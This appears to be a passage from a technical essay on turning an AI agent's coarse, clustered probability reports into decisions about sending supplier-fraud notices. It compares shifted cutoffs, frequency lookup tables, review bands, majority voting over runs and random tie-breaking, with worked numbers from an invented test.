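A manager who puts the ratio between 8 and 12 is unsure by a factor of 1.5. Going from 90% to 95% raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1, so at the top of the scale the agent's reported probabilities are coarser than the manager's estimate of the ratio.

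Whether the manager's doubt about the ratio matters depends on where the focal values fall. Suppliers at 90 stop getting notices when the ratio exceeds 9, which is within the range from 8 to 12, so the choice of ratio determines whether any of them get notices. If the range were 10 to 18 and the agent stated only multiples of five, every ratio in it would produce the same notices, and the managers would not need to agree on one.

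The objection is also right about the average harm if the agent is calibrated. A wrong decision adds expected harm equal to (*C*ₐ + *C*ᵢ) times the distance between the true probability and the cutoff, a rescaled version of the regret that Shi and colleagues use. Suppose the 70 suppliers at 90 in the invented test have true probabilities spread evenly from 87.5 to 92.5 percent, and the ratio really is 9. Sending all 70 notices is wrong for half of the suppliers, whose true probabilities are on average 1.25 points below the cutoff. The total extra harm equals that of about four missed frauds.

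But only 45 of those 70 suppliers were frauds. Sending the notices means 25 false ones, each as harmful as 9 missed frauds, so the total harm equals 225 missed frauds. Sending none misses 45. The wrong choice therefore adds harm equal to 180 missed frauds instead of four. Most of this comes from overconfidence, which can't be excused by a vague cutoff.

### A cutoff between focal values

The simplest fix is to set the cutoff at 87.5 or 92.5 instead of 90, and to list which reported values pass. At 87.5, any whole number from 88 up triggers a notice. At 92.5, a 95 passes but a 90 does not. This makes it clear whether a report of 90 passes, and it prevents a tiny rounding error in the software from changing the decision.

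The list of confidence levels a model uses is usually short. Sun and colleagues tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. Across 25 combinations of model and question set, the models gave between 1 and 13 distinct levels, with a median of six. The count treats a confident "no" and an equally confident "yes" as one level, so the number could differ for a rule that acts only on "yes". GPT-5-nano gave a single level on all three sets. Listing the levels for such a model would immediately show that it offers no usable cutoff.

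Moving the cutoff into a gap does not break up the cluster. Unless the software draws lots, as Sun and colleagues point out, cases with the same value pass or fail together, and in their data a median of 58 percent of cases shared the commonest level. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an upper bound on the accuracy that ties can cost a system that handles only its most confident cases:

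$$\varepsilon_{\text{tie}} \le \frac{\kappa}{n},$$

where κ is the size of the largest tied group and *n* the number of cases. With 58 percent of cases in one group, the bound is 58 percentage points, which is too loose to reassure anyone.

If the managers later raise the cutoff from 87.5 to 92.5, the same 70 suppliers still drop out at once, but the managers can now see that beforehand. The rule therefore prevents accidental jumps in the number of notices but doesn't make deliberate ones smaller. It also doesn't make repeat runs more consistent, because an agent that alternates between 90 and 95 will give opposite verdicts whether the cutoff is 91, 92.5 or 94.

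### Replacing each value with its observed frequency

The company could also stop reading "90" as a probability and treat it as the name of a category. It would look up how often suppliers in that category turned out to be frauds and compare that frequency with the cutoff. In the invented test of 1,000 suppliers, the lookup table would be:

| Stated value | Suppliers | Frauds | Observed frequency |
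|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 35 | 30 | 86% |
| 90 | 70 | 45 | 64% |
| 85 | 80 | 10 | 13% |
| 80 | 210 | 10 | 5% |
| Below 80 | 605 | 5 | 1% |

With a ratio of 9, no category reaches the required 90 percent, so the company should send no automatic notices. The evidence that the 90s fall short is strong, since their true frequency is probably between 53 and 75 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). The evidence for the 95s is weak, because 30 frauds among 35 suppliers are compatible with a true frequency of about 71 to 94 percent, a range that includes the cutoff.

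Checking more cases reduces the margin of error slowly. If 85 percent of 200 checked suppliers with the same stated probability are frauds, the margin is still about 5 points either way, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,200 checked suppliers. The agent wrote "95" for 35 suppliers in 1,000, so finding 200 of them would mean reviewing about 5,700 suppliers. Real fraud is also likely to be much rarer than the one in ten assumed here. Sun and colleagues used datasets in which 62 to 66 percent of the answers were positive, and leave severe imbalance an open question.

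If investigators look only at suppliers the company has reported, nobody learns how many of the suppliers rated 85 were frauds. To find out, the company would have to investigate a random sample of the suppliers that did not meet the cutoff.

A lookup table can also go out of date or fail on new kinds of cases. Šuppa and Kopčan fitted cutoffs on English data to allow 5 percent errors, then applied them to German and French versions of a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another. The error rates were 7.8 to 12.4 percent. Li and colleagues adjusted Jev's probabilities using a small set of labelled cases. On new cases, the adjustment improved the probabilities for one task and worsened them for two. In the robot experiment by Shi and colleagues, choosing a new cutoff after training removed the loss that the old one caused, but making that choice required the true outcome probabilities,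 which the training method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Even an accurate lookup table leaves two suppliers at 90 tied. Sun and colleagues note that order-preserving recalibration cannot create new values, so a score with four values still offers only four thresholds. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, divide the gap between a real classifier and one with a perfect ranking into five sources of error. Order-preserving recalibration did little to close this gap because it rarely changed the ranking, while calibrators that used more information about each case did better. A lookup table has no such information, though it might reverse the order of the 80s and 85s.

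The table therefore helps mainly by correcting overconfidence. The number of notices still jumps when the cutoff crosses an observed frequency, and can also jump when the table changes. If new cases lift the estimate for the 95s from 89 to 91 percent, every supplier at 95 starts to pass. The disagreement rate falls only if the table puts the values an agent alternates between on the same side of the cutoff. At the current estimates, neither 90 nor 95 passes, so switching between them no longer changes the decision.

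### A middle band for review

Instead of choosing between a notice and nothing, the company could gather more evidence on uncertain suppliers. Somebody might phone the supplier to confirm the new bank details, or an accountant might read the file. If this costs *k* and always reveals the truth, it is the cheapest option when

$$\frac{k}{C_i} < p < 1 - \frac{k}{C_a}.$$

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow, in which a classifier declines to answer when the expected harm of its best answer exceeds the harm of declining. If a false alarm does 9 times as much harm as a missed fraud, and a review does half as much, cases should go to review when the probability of fraud is between 50 and 94.4 percent.

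If the rule used stated values, a report of 95 would trigger a notice without review because it is above the band. But the observed frequencies for reports of 90 and 95 are 64 and 86 percent, which are both inside the band. The table compares the rules on the invented test, with total harm counted in missed frauds.

| Rule | Notices without review | Reviews | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify at 90 and above | 105 | 0 | 295 |
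| Notify at 95 | 35 | 0 | 115 |
| Notify at 95, review at 90 | 35 | 70 | 105 |
| Never notify | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Review at 90 and above | 0 | 105 | 77.5 |

Reviewing both groups does the least harm if the reviewers are always right. If they are not, the company can only give a range for recall and the false positive rate. *The Fuzzy ROC* (Parmigiani, 2019) describes how to plot the bounds on a classifier's error rates when it leaves a grey zone unclassified. If the company notifies at 95 and reviews at 90, recall is between 30 percent (the reviewers clear everyone) and 75 percent (they report everyone), and the false positive rate is between 0.6 and 3.3 percent.

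Clusters of cases can sit at both edges of a band. Extending the band from 90 down to 85 adds 80 reviews at once to find 10 frauds. The number of notices becomes less sensitive to the cutoff, but the reviewers' workload becomes more sensitive to it.

The band has a similar effect on repeat runs. In the earlier model of rounding, a supplier at an underlying level of 90 gets opposite verdicts from two runs 19 percent of the time under a plain cutoff of 95. With reviews at 90, the two runs lead to different treatment 36 percent of the time, because there are now two cutoffs. But in only about 2 percent of pairs does one run lead to a notice and the other to no action. In the other pairs that differ, one run leads to a review and the other does not.

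Li and colleagues tested a band with a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, as the reviewer. Their system accepted Jev's choice between two responses when Jev's confidence was at least 0.9 and sent the other pairs to GPT-6. In a test on 1,610 new pairs, it sent 31.5 percent to GPT-6, and these included 85 percent of Jev's errors. The combined system was right 93.4 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent for GPT-6 alone.

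That success depended on Jev's errors having low confidence. Models that write out their probabilities can be much more confident in their errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 0.9 or more for 53 percent of its errors on one set of pairs and 68 percent on a harder set. When the researchers reversed the order of the two responses, about half of the choices that Gemini changed also had a confidence that high. A review band that stopped at 0.9 would miss most of those errors and many of the choices that changed with the order.

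Setting the edges of a band also requires local data. Li and colleagues looked for the lowest cutoff that kept accuracy within two percentage points of GPT-6's. When they relied on the measured loss in about 100 labelled cases, the true loss exceeded two points about 45 percent of the time. They reduced this risk to about 5 percent by requiring that even a pessimistic estimate, the lower end of a confidence interval, stay within the limit. On one set of 100 pairs, a cutoff of 0.9 lost exactly two points but had a pessimistic estimate of 4.3, so the stricter method gave a cutoff of 0.95, which sent more pairs to GPT-6.

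### A majority of five runs

The company could run the agent five times and send a notice if at least three runs pass. If each run passes independently with probability *q*, the majority passes with probability

$$Q = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} q^j (1-q)^{5-j},$$

and two such majorities disagree with probability 2*Q*(1 − *Q*).

| Chance that one run passes | Disagreement between single runs | Disagreement between majorities of five |
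|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 2% |
| 20% | 32% | 11% |
| 30% | 42% | 27% |
| 40% | 48% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting makes fairly stable verdicts very stable but hardly helps the least stable ones. For a supplier with a 40 percent chance of passing, the company would need more than 90 runs to get the disagreement rate below 5 percent. The benefit is larger over a whole set of cases. With the same noise and 1,000 suppliers spread evenly from 80 to 100, voting reduces the expected number with opposite verdicts from about 113 to 60, but takes five times as many runs.

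The company can also use close votes by sending every 3–2 split to a reviewer. For a supplier with a 40 percent chance of passing on each run, two sets of five runs would then lead to a notice from one set and no action from the other only about 6 percent of the time. In most of the other pairs, at least one set leads to a review.

A majority vote over five runs does not break up the clusters. At least three of the five numbers reach the cutoff exactly when their median does, and the median is one of the numbers the agent wrote, so it is usually a focal value too. If the agent writes "90" for a supplier in nearly every run, the vote will nearly always pass at a cutoff of 90 and fail at 91. Averaging the five numbers would preserve more information. Voting also does not correct overconfidence.

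The five runs need not be identical. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) reports a five-run agreement score based on rewording the prompt for each run at temperature zero. The paper notes that this score measures sensitivity to paraphrase rather than variation from random sampling. If the company varied the wording of the instructions or the layout of the payment records between runs, the vote would also reduce some of the effects of wording and layout.

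If one of the five runs fails, the remaining four yes-or-no votes can tie, and the company needs a tie-break. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), a study of voting among several models, compares options such as a fixed order, abstaining and a random choice. On average, a random choice scores the mean of the tied candidates, so another tie-break does better only if it picks better-than-average candidates. When a notice is at stake, reviewing a tied case is safer than settling it by a fixed order or at random.

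### Drawing lots among tied suppliers

If a company's limit on notices falls inside a group of suppliers with the same number, and it has no other information about them, it can only choose among them at random. Suppose it can follow up 60 notices. It sends one to each of the 35 suppliers at 95 and draws 25 of the 70 at 90. Each of the 70 has the same chance of selection, so the 25 notices should include, on average, 25 × 45/70, or about 16 frauds. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026), which ranks items by votes that often tie, also computes the average result of such draws directly instead of simulating them.

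Statisticians use the same device to hit a target error rate. In the Neyman–Pearson theory of tests, the aim is to detect as many true cases as possible at a fixed false positive rate α. If the test score *S* takes only a few values, there may be no cutoff that gives exactly α. The test then rejects the "innocent" hypothesis whenever *S* is above some value *c*, and with probability ν when *S* equals *c*:

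$$\alpha = P(S > c \mid \text{innocent}) + \nu\,P(S = c \mid \text{innocent}).$$

Suppose the company will accept a false positive rate of 2 percent, or 18 of the 900 innocent suppliers. Reporting every supplier at 95 includes 5 innocent ones, which leaves room for 13 of the 25 innocent suppliers at 90, so ν is 13/25, or 52 percent. A plain cutoff within the limit reaches at most 30 percent recall, and reporting some of the 90s at random raises that to about 53 percent. The false positive rate will average 2 percent over many draws if future suppliers resemble the past ones, but a single draw can give a higher or lower rate. Some conformal methods, which use past cases to give predictions a guaranteed error rate, also break ties at random so that the rate equals the target instead of falling below it.

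Franc and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers that may decline to answer. When the goal is to handle as many cases as possible within a target error rate, or to make as few errors as possible while handling a target share of cases, the best rule may have to accept cases exactly at the threshold with some fixed probability. If the harms are known, however, a fixed rule does just as well, because a case exactly at the threshold has the same expected harm whether it is accepted or declined. A company that believes a false notice is nine times as bad as a missed fraud has no reason to choose at random among suppliers with a 64 percent chance of being frauds.

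Breaking ties at random helps only when the target falls inside a tied group, and in practice the gain can be small. When Sun and colleagues added random noise to stated confidences, the share of cases the system could handle automatically did not change in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

Random draws let the company change the number of notices gradually instead of in jumps, by raising ν from 0 to 100 percent. But, like added noise, they make repeat verdicts less stable unless the company stores each supplier's first draw.

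An arbitrary fixed order would be worse, because software that takes the first 25 suppliers at 90 in its file might always pick the oldest accounts. Sinhal and colleagues avoided this problem when they scored a medical model whose confidence took only four values. They shuffled the tied cases 200 times and averaged the results. They also compared pairs of independent shuffles to measure how much the results depended on the random order, and found that neither the number of distinct values nor the share of ties predicted the size of this effect.

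Drawing lots would still be hard to justify to a supplier that the company reported, because a notice to an outside authority is an accusation, and an accusation should rest on evidence about the accused. A lottery can be a fair way to share a burden that nobody deserves more than anyone else, which is one reason people accept random tax audits, but choosing a taxpayer for a random audit doesn't imply that they have done anything wrong.

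Random selection is easier to defend when the company is choosing whom to review. If its staff can read only 60 files, they could read all 35 files rated 95 and a random 25 of those rated 90. Adding a few random files with lower ratings would help estimate how many frauds the cutoff misses and provide outcomes missing from the frequency table.
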